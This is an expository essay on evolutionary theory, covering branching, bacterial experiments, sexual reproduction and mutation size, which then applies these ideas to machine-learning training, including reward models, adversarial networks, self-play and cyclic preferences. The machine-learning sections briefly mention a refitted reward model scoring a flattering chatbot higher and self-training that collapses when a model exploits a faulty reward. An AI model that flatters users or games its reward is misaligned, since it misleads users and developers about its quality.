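When a population branches, some of its properties may still improve. *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) examined three of them: the growth rate without crowding (r), the number of individuals at equilibrium, and resilience, the speed at which numbers return to equilibrium after a disturbance. In the paper's model, each type's growth rate is r minus the competition it experiences.

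| What the evolving trait affects | What evolution maximizes |
|---|---|
| Only r | r, abundance and resilience |
| r and the type's own sensitivity to competition | Abundance only |
| r and how strongly each pair of types competes | In general, none of the three |

Only the last case allows branching. In the first two, all residents affect a mutant through their total number, so there is one feedback variable and two types cannot coexist. There can also be only one feedback variable when competition depends on both types. If the strength of competition is the product of the mutant's sensitivity and the resident's effect on others, evolution maximizes r divided by sensitivity, which is the most crowding a type can tolerate, as in the Hassell model.

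Rohr and Loeuille also followed a population through branching. Total abundance and resilience rose as the two types diverged and competed less, but neither reached the highest value possible for a coexisting pair. Similarly, in the bird example, a single type at 0 has an abundance of 1, and the pair at −0.49 and 0.49 has a total of 1.55. A pair at −0.58 and 0.58 would reach 1.58, but selection does not take the population there, because each type evolves according to the success of its own mutants, and a mutant that moves outwards gets only part of the benefit of reduced competition.

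### Bacteria that divide glucose and acetate

The best experimental candidates for branching come from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It grows fast on glucose and releases acetate, which it can use as a poorer food. When glucose runs out, the cells pause before switching to acetate.

Friesen, Saxer and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental evidence for sympatric ecological diversification due to frequency-dependent competition in Escherichia coli*, grew initially uniform bacteria in well-mixed flasks containing glucose and acetate, moving a sample to fresh medium every day. After 1,000 generations they found two types living together. One grew faster on glucose but was slow to switch to acetate, the other switched quickly, and each had the advantage when it was rare.

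In *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, Herron and Doebeli (2013) followed three such populations for about 1,200 generations and sequenced DNA from samples frozen along the way. All three populations split into the same two types. Mutations often affected the same genes in different populations, and sometimes the same position in the DNA. The order of the mutations suggested that the spread of one type changed the food supply in a way that let the other invade.

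Bacteria can also produce a second food themselves. *Repeated evolution of an acetate-crossfeeding polymorphism in long-term populations of Escherichia coli* (Treves, Manning and Adams, 1998) describes 12 populations that were supplied only with glucose. In six of them, a type evolved that lived partly on acetate released by other bacteria in the population. The R-star rule would predict a single winner if glucose were the only feedback variable, but acetate was a second one.

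In a much longer experiment, Richard Lenski's group has kept 12 populations on glucose since 1988. *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) reports that separate lineages coexisted for a long time in at least nine of them. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) examines two types from one of these populations soon after they had separated. The researchers disabled genes throughout the genome and measured the mutants' invasion fitness in different mixtures of the two types. The effect of disabling a gene often depended on the mixture, as expected if the two types create different environments.

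Svardal and colleagues distinguish adaptive diversity of this kind from diversity with other causes. Types may differ in ways that do not affect success, or mutation may replace harmful variants as fast as selection removes them. Neither process gives both types an advantage when rare, so the bacterial experiments are evidence against both explanations. A third explanation applies to organisms with two copies of each gene, where individuals with two different copies may do best. This is ruled out for *Escherichia coli*, which normally has one copy, but it complicates the whole theory for sexual species.

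A single large mutation could also carry a bacterium straight into a region where two types can coexist, and this is harder to rule out. The result may look like branching even if the original population was never near a fitness minimum. Branching requires that selection first favoured change in one direction, and that mutants on both sides of the resident could invade at the time of the split. Afterwards, intermediate types should lose to both extremes. Repeated splits in the same direction, as in Herron and Doebeli's populations, are consistent with branching but would also occur if the same large mutation were readily available each time.

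Frozen samples allow a more direct test. Researchers could revive bacteria from just before a split, make mutants that switch to acetate slightly sooner or later, and measure whether both kinds increase when rare. They would need to use the food conditions the population had created at that moment, since the same mutants might give a different result in fresh medium.

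## Sex, large mutations and finite populations

The bacterial experiments suit the theory because *Escherichia coli* clones itself and a flask holds vast numbers of well-mixed cells. Many other organisms reproduce sexually, some live in small populations, and some mutations have large effects. These facts could undermine any of three conclusions, listed from most to least robust: that most ecologies have no optimization principle, that evolution ends at particular trait values, and that a population can split at a branching point.

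Adaptive dynamics is the study of how traits evolve through successive invasions by mutants that differ slightly from the resident population. Waxman and Gavrilets reviewed it in 2005 through 20 questions and concluded that its approximations are useful but valid only under some restrictions. Researchers who replied to the review disagreed about how severe those restrictions are.

### A rare allele in a sexual population

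A sexual parent passes on half of its genes, so its offspring may not belong to its own type. But a gene variant, or allele, still copies itself. Suppose every resident has two copies of allele A and a mutation creates allele a. While a is rare, nearly all its carriers are heterozygotes, with one copy of each allele, and nearly all of them mate with AA residents. About half of their offspring are also heterozygotes, so the carriers multiply like a clone and have an invasion fitness. Gyllenberg and colleagues count an individual's reproduction as half the offspring it mothers plus half the offspring it fathers. This makes R0 equal to 1 in an established population, as it is for clones.

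The selection gradient G(X) therefore keeps its meaning. For one trait and small mutations, Metz and Geritz give the speed of evolution in a sexual population as

dX/dt = 2 × Ne × θ × v × G(X).

Here Ne is the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects the population, θ is the probability of a mutation per birth, and v is the variance of the mutational steps. Metz and de Kovel (2013), among others, developed this "canonical equation". The factor 2 arises because the first carriers have one copy of the new allele, while everyone eventually has two, which changes the trait twice as much. This factor is absent for clones, so sex alters the speed of evolution but not the trait values at which G is zero.

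### Invasion without replacement

Complications can begin once the mutant allele is common, because aa individuals then appear, and they played no part in the invasion. Suppose that crowding affects all types equally, so that the chance of surviving to breed would be an optimization principle for clones:

| Genotype | Chance of surviving to breed | Share of newborns once the alleles settle |
|---|---|---|
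| AA | 0.40 | 4/9 |
| Aa | 0.50 | 4/9 |
| aa | 0.30 | 1/9 |

Allele a at first spreads by 25 percent a generation, because its carriers have a 0.50 chance of surviving instead of 0.40. It stops spreading when it makes up a third of all copies of the gene, because if it were more common, too many of its copies would end up in aa individuals. Average survival is then 0.43. A clone with a 0.50 chance of surviving would take over, but heterozygotes cannot, because some of their offspring are homozygous.

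In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that may make several temporary stops before its last one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, and ecology determines the last. In the example, a new allele B might give all its carriers a survival chance of 0.50, whatever their other allele. It would spread by 15 percent a generation at first and would eventually replace both A and a, though slowly.

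Allele B is possible only if the genetic system can produce it. Theorists often assume that there are no genetic constraints, meaning that mutants can produce any feasible type in the residents' genetic backgrounds. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, an ESS calculated from the ecology alone also resists every mutant allele. The R0 of a mutant allele is a weighted average of the R0s of all the kinds of individual that carry it, so if no feasible type has an R0 above 1 in the residents' environment, no mutant allele can either.

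The proof covers constant environments in which all individuals start life in the same state. It is still unclear whether populations always reach the last stop, and nobody can yet predict which traits are free of lasting constraints. The assumption is therefore reasonable but unproven for a trait that many genes affect in many ways.

Small mutations alone prevent most stalemates in which both alleles persist. If a mutation changes the trait only slightly, heterozygotes usually lie about halfway between the two homozygotes. When Aa is better than AA because it is closer to a peak of ψ, aa is normally closer still, so allele a takes over. This can fail near the peak. If the peak is at 0, AA has a trait value of 0.2 and Aa has a value of 0, then aa has a value of −0.2, so the heterozygote is best and both alleles persist. Metz and Geritz find that this can happen once a population is within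 two of the largest mutational steps of a singular strategy. They consider the problem minor in practice, since real populations at best form clouds of trait values near a calculated ESS.

Sex does not create optimization principles where the ecology lacks them. In the simple case covered by the proof, sexual and clonal populations have the same ESSes, so a function that predicted the outcome for one under every constraint would also predict it for the other. Sex can even destroy a ranking. In the survival example, the types have a clear order, but alleles A and a can each invade the other, so no score can rank the two alleles.

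### From branching to species

Gourbiere and Mallet, in *Has adaptive dynamics contributed to the understanding of adaptive and sympatric speciation?*, confirm that branching points occur under the same ecological conditions for clones and for sexual populations in which alleles have additive effects. But sexual populations behave differently at the branching point. Suppose two types in the competition model with birds' beaks have reached −0.3 and 0.3. A bird at 0 then has an invasion fitness of about −0.07, but random mating between the two types keeps producing such birds, so the population becomes more variable without dividing into two species.

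Two species can form only if birds mate mainly with their own kind (assortative mating). In 1999 Ulf Dieckmann and Michael Doebeli published simulations in which this preference evolved together with the ecological trait. *Adaptive dynamics as a mathematical tool for studying the ecology of speciation* (Doebeli and Dieckmann, 2005) distinguishes two versions. In the first, birds choose mates by the ecological trait itself, such as beak size, so selection against intermediate beaks directly favours choosier birds. In the second, they choose by a neutral marker, such as plumage colour. Colour must first become associated with beak size, and the reshuffling of genes in each generation tends to break that association. Speciation occurred in both versions, but less easily in the second.

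Gourbiere and Mallet doubt that these results are robust. The simulations gave rare types the same access to suitable mates as common ones. When five to ten genes affect the trait and rare types have more trouble finding mates, the preference must be 2.5 to 5 times stronger for the population to split. Raising the number of genes from five to 50 doubles the required strength under this more realistic rule and increases it twentyfold under the original one. Populations can also escape the pressure to split. If dominance evolves so that heterozygotes resemble one of the extremes, selection no longer removes them. If competition is very narrow, a single broad range of beak sizes can match the food supply, much like the continuous range of types in Roughgarden's solution.

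Waxman and Gavrilets also objected that the mutation rate of one in a thousand per gene was too high. Doebeli and Dieckmann replied that each "gene" in the model stands for a long stretch of DNA. With ten such copies per individual, about one newborn in a hundred carries a new mutation, which means 5 to 10 mutations per generation in populations of 500 to 1,000. At a rate of one in a million, a population of 1,000 would have one mutation every hundred generations, which they thought far too few for a trait like body size. In new simulations with a tenfold lower rate, speciation still occurred, though more slowly.

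They also put choosy females at a disadvantage. When birds chose by the ecological trait, species still formed if the choosiest female lost 35 percent of her chances to reproduce, or if each female could inspect only 20 males. When birds chose by a neutral marker, species formed in runs with a 15 percent loss or a limit of 200 males. Doebeli and Dieckmann defend the limit of 200 by noting that inspecting a mate may take only a glance.

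These runs show that speciation can occur even when mating has costs, but they cover only selected combinations of costs, genes and competition, so they don't show how often it occurs in nature. Meszéna (2005), in *Adaptive Dynamics*, supports the idea that ecological competition can create species but agrees that a branching point does not by itself predict speciation. For sexual organisms, the theory therefore predicts selection against intermediates, and a separate model of mating is needed to determine whether two species result.

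### Small steps and large jumps

Meszéna bases adaptive dynamics on the single idea that the relative numbers of two very similar types hardly affect the environment. If two types of bird prefer food sizes that differ by a thousandth of a millimetre, the environment is almost the same whichever type is common. A mutant that starts with an advantage therefore keeps it until the resident has disappeared.

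In the competition model, when residents have a trait value of 0.6, a mutant at 0.59 has an invasion fitness of +0.0061. After the mutant has taken over, the old type's invasion fitness is −0.0058, which is nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For a mutant at 0.5, the two values are +0.072 and −0.036, so the first is twice the size of the second. The smaller the mutational step, the more any smooth model resembles one with an optimization principle, except near a singular strategy. Waxman and Gavrilets had questioned whether invasion implies replacement. Meszéna concedes that they were right to treat the matter as unsettled, because a formal proof by Stefan Geritz had only just appeared.

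The argument also requires the environment to change smoothly as the resident evolves. Kisdi (2020), in *TPB and the invasion of adaptive dynamics*, describes a model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams in which it does not. Active prey feed well, and when there are many, each is fairly safe because the predators are busy eating others. A type that hides more can still spread. Predators then have fewer active prey to catch, so each active animal runs a higher risk, which favours even more hiding. Eventually the prey feed too little to replace their losses and the population collapses, so small mutations that each had positive invasion fitness lead to extinction instead of an ESS.

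When an optimization principle exists, the only effect of large mutations is to help a population reach the highest peak of ψ. Without one, a mutation that crosses a valley in the fitness landscape can change the kind of outcome. In the competition model with narrow competition, a resident at 0.6 evolves by small steps towards the branching point at 0. But a mutant at 1.2, beyond the valley, has an invasion fitness of 0.16 and can invade. The resident can also invade a population of this mutant, so the two types coexist long before small steps would have brought the population to the branching point.

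A large mutation can also determine where evolution ends. Kisdi explains that a pair of types that no mutant can invade may exist while a single type is still a local ESS. Small mutations leave the population at the single type, but a large one may start its evolution towards the pair. In that case, one cannot predict how many types will evolve from the ecology alone.

Barton and Polechova (2005), in *The limitations of adaptive dynamics as a model of evolution*, consider such cases important because successful mutations often have large effects. They argue that evolution then follows a different and inherently random pattern. They add that selection becomes very weak in models of competition for a continuous resource once several types are established. In the bird example, a mutant at 0.5 has an invasion fitness of 0.31 when all residents are at 0, but only 0.06 when types at −1, 0 and 1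 share the habitat. When selection is weaker, chance has more influence over which mutants succeed.

Meszéna replies that the approach openly assumes mutations too small to jump across a fitness minimum, and that its users check this assumption in every model. This answers the charge that the assumption was hidden, but not the empirical point that many traits may violate it.

Barton and Polechova criticize methods that rely on local fitness gradients, but they accept the broader idea of studying evolution through successive invasions. The theorem about optimization principles belongs to that broader idea. It uses only the signs of invasion fitness and requires ψ to work for every pair of types, however different. The theorem therefore still holds when mutations are large, but predictions about branching and about which end point a population reaches become less certain.

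### Chance in finite populations

In a finite population, even a mutant with negative invasion fitness can take over by luck. In a standard model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, so the population stays at N. If a single mutant reproduces r times as successfully as the residents, its probability of taking over is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A mutant that is neither better nor worse has a probability of 1/N. The size of the population determines how much a small difference matters:

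| Mutant | Population of 100 | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent better | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Equally good | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 percent worse | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Stephen Proulx and Troy Day argued in 2001 that theorists studying finite populations should look at the probability that a mutant takes over instead of the sign of its invasion fitness. A natural test is whether this probability is above or below 1/N, where N is the population size.

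Optimization can still fail under the new test. In *Effect of Feedback between Environment and Finite Population*, Han and Wang (2023) simulated two types in a population of 100, each with its own resource. In one version, each type used up its resource when common. A single invader was then more likely to take over than it would have been without feedback, and even the initially inferior type's chance could exceed the neutral value of 1/100. With strong enough feedback, each type does better than neutral when it invades the other, so no score can rank them. In another version, each type improved its resource when common, and a single invader's chance of taking over fell towards zero, even for the initially better type. These outcomes correspond to mutual invasion and mutual exclusion in large populations. The model is very simple, but it shows that both obstacles to optimization can persist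 in a population of only 100.

Adaptive dynamics ignores most of this randomness. Nicolas Champagnat, Régis Ferrière and Sylvie Méléard justified this by starting from individuals that reproduce, mutate and die at random. When the population becomes very large and mutations very rare, evolution becomes a sequence in which one type replaces another. If the mutational steps also shrink towards zero, the sequence becomes the smooth path described by the canonical equation. Adaptive dynamics is one of several possible limits of the same process. Kisdi notes that other assumptions about the size and frequency of mutations lead to quite different equations, some of which remain random.

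Meszéna says that the early luck of mutants affects the speed of evolution but not the position or type of its singular strategies. That is correct for large populations. In small ones, branching is the first prediction to fail, because selection near a branching point is so weak. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when the population size multiplied by the mutant's advantage is well above 1. For the birds and mutations of 0.01, the numbers are:

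| Resident | Advantage of a mutant 0.01 away | Population size at which the product is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (moving towards 0) | 0.0061 | About 160 |
| 0 (at the branching point) | 0.00015 | About 6,700 |

A population of 1,000 would thus evolve towards the branching point fairly reliably but would not split there easily. With mutations of 0.1, the advantage at the branching point is 100 times larger, and a few hundred birds would be enough for a split. Several small mutations may also accumulate by chance, so a small population may still split, but later.

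Kisdi describes a result by Florence Débarre and Sarah Otto that populations large enough to branch, but too small to do so reliably, switch at random between low and high diversity. Diversity can increase the number of individuals, which makes further diversification easier, while a uniform population stays smaller and loses variation more readily.

### Many mutants at once

The assumption that mutations are rare is strict. Suppose that a population of one million has one relevant mutation in every ten million births, or about one every ten generations. If each gives an advantage of 1 percent, about one in a hundred avoids dying out by chance while it is still rare, so a successful mutant starts to spread about every 1,000 generations. It needs about 2,800 generations to take over, so others start to spread before it has finished.

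According to Kisdi, the main results do not depend on how frequent mutations are. For small steps, Meszéna's argument explains why: several similar types together create nearly the same environment as one type with their average trait. Lion, Sasaki and Boots (2023), in *Extending eco-evolutionary theory with oligomorphic dynamics*, go further and let a clonal population contain a lot of variation from the start. They describe it as a few clusters of types and track the size, average trait and variance of each. A cluster's average trait changes at a rate equal to its variance multiplied by the slope of the fitness landscape there. If the cluster is bell-shaped, its variance V changes at the rate

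dV/dt = V² × (curvature of the fitness landscape).

The cluster narrows at a fitness maximum, where the curvature is negative, apart from the variation that new mutations add. Positive curvature at a branching point widens the cluster until it splits. The average trait settles under the same condition that makes a singular strategy attract populations, and the variance settles under the condition that makes that strategy resist invasion. The long-term predictions of adaptive dynamics therefore still hold.

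The equation also gives an estimate of how long branching takes, 1/(V × curvature), where V is the initial variance. In the bird example, the curvature at 0 is 3. If growth rates are per generation, a population with a standard deviation of 0.05 should split after about 130 generations, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 after about 3,300. These figures are rough and probably too low, since populations split too quickly under this method when Lion and colleagues compared it with a full simulation.

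Trait variation affects the path of evolution more than its endpoint. Lion and colleagues simulated consumers of a single resource whose trait increased reproduction at the expense of survival. With little initial variation, the average trait fell slowly to its ESS value. With two very different clusters, it first rose because temporary conditions favored the fast-reproducing cluster, then fell sharply below the ESS value and finally climbed back to it. A similar temporary reversal can occur in a model with an optimization principle. In the Hassell model, the faster grower at first increases in frequency in an almost empty habitat despite its lower ψ, so average ψ can fall for a while if evolution is as fast as ecological change.

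### When the condition nearly holds

The competition model shows how much of the optimization picture survives under weak frequency dependence, when a model nearly has an optimization principle. If competition is very wide, the carrying capacity K is almost such a principle. If K has a width of 1, the outcome depends on the width of competition as follows:

| Width of competition | Pairs of types that can coexist | Result of small mutations |
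|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All pairs on opposite sides of 0, and pairs on the same side if one is more than 1.67 times as far out | The population splits at 0 |
| 2 | Pairs on opposite sides, if their distances from 0 differ by a factor of less than 1.67 | A single type at 0 |
| 5 | Pairs on opposite sides, if the factor is less than 1.08 | A single type at 0 |
| Unlimited | None | A single type at 0 |

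With a width of 5, K is not exactly an optimization principle, and types at −0.3 and 0.3 can coexist even though K has the same value at both. A mutant at 0.2 has an invasion fitness of 0.02 against the pair, and once it has replaced them, neither can return. The population is then uniform again and closer to the peak of K. The proof by Metz and Geritz that such pairs are temporary requires that the departure from an exact principle be small and that the approximate ψ have finitely many peaks and troughs, all clearly curved and all of different heights.

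The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose that K has two peaks of equal height, perhaps because two sizes of seed are equally plentiful. If competition has a finite width, a rare type on one peak faces slightly less competition than the common type on the other. Each type can therefore invade the other, and both can persist, however small this advantage is. With unequal peaks 2 units apart and a competition width of 5, the type on the lower peak can still invade if that peak is less than about 8 percent lower than the other. A biologist who treats K as an approximate optimization principle therefore has to compare the strength of the neglected feedback with the difference in height between the peaks.

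## Which machine learning set-ups have a fixed ranking of models

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to raise some measure of success. The training conditions stay fixed in some set-ups, but in others the model faces an opponent or a judge that changes in response to it. The questions Metz and colleagues asked about ecologies therefore apply to training set-ups too. One can ask what changes in response to the model, how many numbers are needed to describe that change, and whether one score still ranks all candidate models.

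Their theorem is about populations. The answers in this table extend it to training by analogy and are not an established classification:

| Set-up | What reacts to the learner | Through how many numbers | Does one score rank all models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a fixed dataset | Nothing | None | Yes, the loss |
| Reinforcement learning in a fixed environment | The data, but not the rules that produce them | None | Yes, the expected return |
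| Reward model refitted to the learner's outputs | The reward model | Possibly many | Only if refitting preserves the order |
| Adversarial networks | The opposing network | Usually many | Generally not |
| Self-play | The opponent, a copy of the learner | Depends on the game | Only if the game has no cycles |

### Fixed data and fixed rules

In the simplest set-up, a model learns from a fixed collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, and the loss is its average error on them. Since the examples do not change in response to the model, the effective dimension of the feedback is zero, and minus the loss is an optimization principle. It ranks any two models, whatever limits the designer puts on their size or structure. This no longer holds if deploying a model changes the data. The ranking also does not determine what the finished model pursues.

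*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) compares evolution with this kind of learning. The genotype corresponds to the weights, and the loss is minus the per-capita growth rate. The comparison works only if growth depends on the organism's traits alone.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good outcomes. The learner affects its own data. For example, a robot that learns to open doors starts to see new rooms. This resembles environmental feedback, but the rules that link actions to outcomes stay the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has a fixed expected return, the average total reward it collects when it is used, which depends only on the situations that policy leads to. A mutant, by contrast, has to succeed in conditions that the resident created.

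Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms. The right-hand room always gives a reward of 1. The left-hand room gives 3 if the robot presses a button there and 0 otherwise. A robot that goes right, and would not press the button if it went left, gets 1. If only its direction changes, it gets 0, and if only its response to the button changes, it still gets 1. Training by small changes can therefore get stuck on this policy, even though going left and pressing the button ranks first. The ranking stays the same even if the robot's limited experience does not reveal it. Similarly, small mutations can leave a population on a lower peak of ψ even though a higher one exists.

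### Judges and opponents that adapt

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The chatbot then trains to produce higher-scoring answers. If the reward model stays frozen, the chatbot is training in another fixed environment, and the average score ranks all chatbots.

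A fixed ranking may not exist if developers refit the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers. Suppose that people dislike padding and flattery equally, and that one chatbot pads its answers while another flatters. A reward model fitted only to the padder's answers learns to penalize padding but not flattery, so it scores the flatterer higher, and one fitted only to the flatterer's answers does the reverse. Each chatbot can then replace the other, so no single score ranks them. If developers keep the old comparisons when they add new ones, the reward model can learn both penalties. Refitting then improves the estimate of a fixed score, provided that such a score can represent people's preferences.

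In generative adversarial networks, the reaction is part of the design. One network, the generator, produces artificial pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Suppose that half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs. In the original design, the best discriminator rates a picture's chance of being real as its frequency among real pictures divided by the sum of its frequencies among real and generated ones. Against a generator that makes only perfect cats, it rates cats at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and dogs at 1, so a generator that makes only perfect dogs would get the highest possible rating. Once the discriminator has adapted to the dog generator, the ratings are reversed and the cat generator does better.

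This is the sex-ratio example in another form. If a generator makes equal numbers of cats and dogs, the discriminator comes to rate every picture at one half, so no alternative generator does better or worse. Two numbers describe the discriminator's reaction here, its ratings of cats and of dogs, but real pictures vary in many more ways. One could still rank generators by testing each against the discriminator best adapted to it. But that score does not determine which generator does better against the current discriminator, and that comparison drives training.

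### Self-play and the transitive game

Self-play trains a model against copies of itself, usually in a game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when this leads to lasting progress. Let g(v,w) be the payoff of agent v against agent w, positive if v tends to win. (Their symbol for it is φ, which stands for functions of environments elsewhere in this theory.) Both agents play by the same rules, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so

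g(v,w) = −g(w,v).

The antisymmetry condition of Gyllenberg and Service therefore holds automatically, and only a failure of transitivity can prevent a ranking.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each agent has a rating f such that

g(v,w) = f(v) − f(w).

This resembles Metz and Geritz's formula for invasion fitness, a positive factor times a difference in scores. Here the rating is the score, and the factor is always 1. The definition for games is thus stricter, since it fixes the size of every win as well as its direction. It becomes somewhat looser in what Balduzzi and colleagues call monotonic games, where the payoff is any increasing function of the difference in ratings. An example is the Elo system used in chess, in which v beats w with probability

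1/(1 + e^(−α[f(v) − f(w)])),

where α is a positive constant.

In a transitive game, training against any fixed opponent would in principle reveal the best agent, but under the Elo formula such training stalls. Once an agent wins 99 percent of its games, a small gain in rating raises its chance of winning only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would at even odds. Self-play avoids this by matching the learner against its latest copy, which is equally strong. The learner's win rate against that copy stays at one half however strong it becomes, much as R0 stays at 1 in an established population. Each new copy is also a harder opponent for every other agent, so the environment keeps getting worse, as pessimization requires.

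In a cyclic game, by contrast, every agent's average payoff against all agents is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc and

g(v,w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

The agent (0, −1) beats (1, 0), (−1, 0) beats (0, −1), (0, 1) beats (−1, 0), and (1, 0) beats (0, 1), so after four clear wins self-play returns to the agent it started with. Which agents beat a given opponent depends only on the opponent's direction from the centre. The feedback is therefore one-dimensional in its effect on winning and losing but not monotone, as with the lizards' throat colours.

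Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating in the transitive part is its average payoff against all agents, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. It is tempting to conclude that a large cyclic part rules out a ranking, but it does not. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of games with three players that shows why. Suppose that A beats B in 55 percent of games and C in 55 percent, while B beats C in 95 percent. If the payoff is the chance of winning minus one half, the decomposition is:

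| Pairing | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| B against C | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| C against A | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |

The players have a clear order, with A first and C last, but the cyclic part is still a perfect rock-paper-scissors game. The transitive part wrongly puts B above A, because B wins 70 percent of its games overall and A wins only 55 percent. Elo ratings fitted to these results also put B above A. Bertrand and colleagues therefore give each player a consistency as well as a strength. In a game with a ranking, the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another is then the difference in their strengths multiplied by both consistencies, which are positive. Metz and Geritz's formula has the same form.

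When no single best agent exists, Balduzzi and colleagues train a population and use its Nash equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no member of the population beats on average. In their preferred method, each agent in the mixture trains only against those it already beats or ties with, which keeps the population diverse. They tested this on two games about dividing limited resources, including one in which players spread ten coins over three areas. The method outperformed self-play across a wide range of amounts of computation.

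### How cyclic real games are

Under a strict reading of the theorem, even noughts and crosses has no optimization principle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this game contains a cycle of at least 47 strategies and that Go contains one of at least 2^1000. In the paper's construction, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. No sensible player would do this, so it is more useful to measure how cyclic the game is among plausible players.

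Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, including Connect Four, small versions of Go and the computer game StarCraft II. For most games, they built about 1,000 agents by varying how far ahead a search program looked and changing its random choices. They also included agents designed to lose. They played the agents against one another, found the Nash equilibrium, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the remaining agents. A large group indicates many agents of similar strength that beat one another in cycles.

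The groups were largest at middling strength and small among the best and worst agents, which gives the games the shape of a spinning top. A simple experiment tested how this shape affects training. It started with a few weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which differed between games, almost always reached the strongest agent. In an artificial game with perfect Elo ratings, a single agent was enough, and in the disc game no population size prevented cycling.

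The StarCraft result is the least secure. Its 900 agents were produced while training DeepMind's AlphaStar, where new agents learned to beat earlier ones, so the shape may reflect the training method as much as the game. But records of human play support the general pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess and also found the most cycling at middling skill. Bertrand and colleagues compared 4.7 million online chess games between strong players with 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. Among pairs of players who had met often, chess appeared fully transitive and StarCraft less so.

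For strong players of many games, then, a single score is a good approximation of who beats whom, like an optimization principle that nearly holds. A learner that starts with good habits, such as by imitating experts, may avoid most of the cycles, while one that starts from random play has to pass through the skill levels where cycles are most common. Bertrand and colleagues note that AlphaStar's developers found that agents trained by self-play in StarCraft forgot how to beat earlier versions of themselves, so they made agents play against all their predecessors to avoid cycles.

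### Preferences that form cycles

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Elo formula to answers instead of players. Each answer's reward serves as its rating, so the rewards put all answers to a question in a single ranking.

A majority's preferences may not fit this formula. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle, which is the transitivity condition again. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons, for example if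 accuracy decides one choice and brevity another.

Liu and colleagues also assume a standard statistical model of how at least three people rank answers. Under this model, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This is a theorem about random rankings, not a measurement of real ones. Also, one cycle among hundreds of answers might hardly affect a chatbot.

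In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, a network estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a single score. Two language models then compete to produce the preferred answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in the example with three people means giving each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the solution mixes several answers exactly when no answer would win a majority against every other.

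General preference models assign several numbers to each answer and combine them as in the disc game, so they can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that such a model may fail to represent an answer that beats every member of a complicated cycle. They add a Bradley–Terry reward to the model, following the decomposition of Balduzzi and colleagues. With one small language model, this addition raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 1.23 percent. Extra flexibility alone might produce a gain this small, so the result is weak evidence that human preferences are strongly cyclic.

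There are more direct measurements for language models that developers use as judges in place of people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts how often a judge's choices among three models are inconsistent with any ranking. It also measures the size of each inconsistency, because a near-tie matters less than a clear reversal. *ELSPR* (2025) cites studies in which even GPT-4 was often inconsistent in this way, and reports that trying six different prompts helped little. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these results do not show whether current models are more consistent or how often people's own choices form cycles. The cycles in people's choices matter more for reward models fitted to human comparisons.

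### Language models as their own opponents

Language models can also generate their own training problems. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains one model in two roles, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and adds the two roles' losses together. This differs from self-play in chess because asking and answering are different tasks, so the two roles' payoffs need not be opposites. The questions change as the model learns, so a model that becomes better at algebra but worse at geometry may look stronger or weaker depending on which questions it now produces.

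The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study in which such training normally collapsed unless developers controlled which examples entered the training data and tied the reward to something outside the model. The survey also reports that long conversations between copies of a model drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic. Neither finding shows that the models beat one another in cycles, since training can also collapse when a model exploits a faulty reward.

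Test results also depend on the opponent. In *SocialGym* (2026), language models play games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, it won 89 percent of games against other models but only 37 percent against itself. A gap like this could appear without a cycle if GPT-5-mini were better than the others in both roles, just as the four-young birds had different values of R0 in different crowds but always ranked first.

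### Where the analogy breaks

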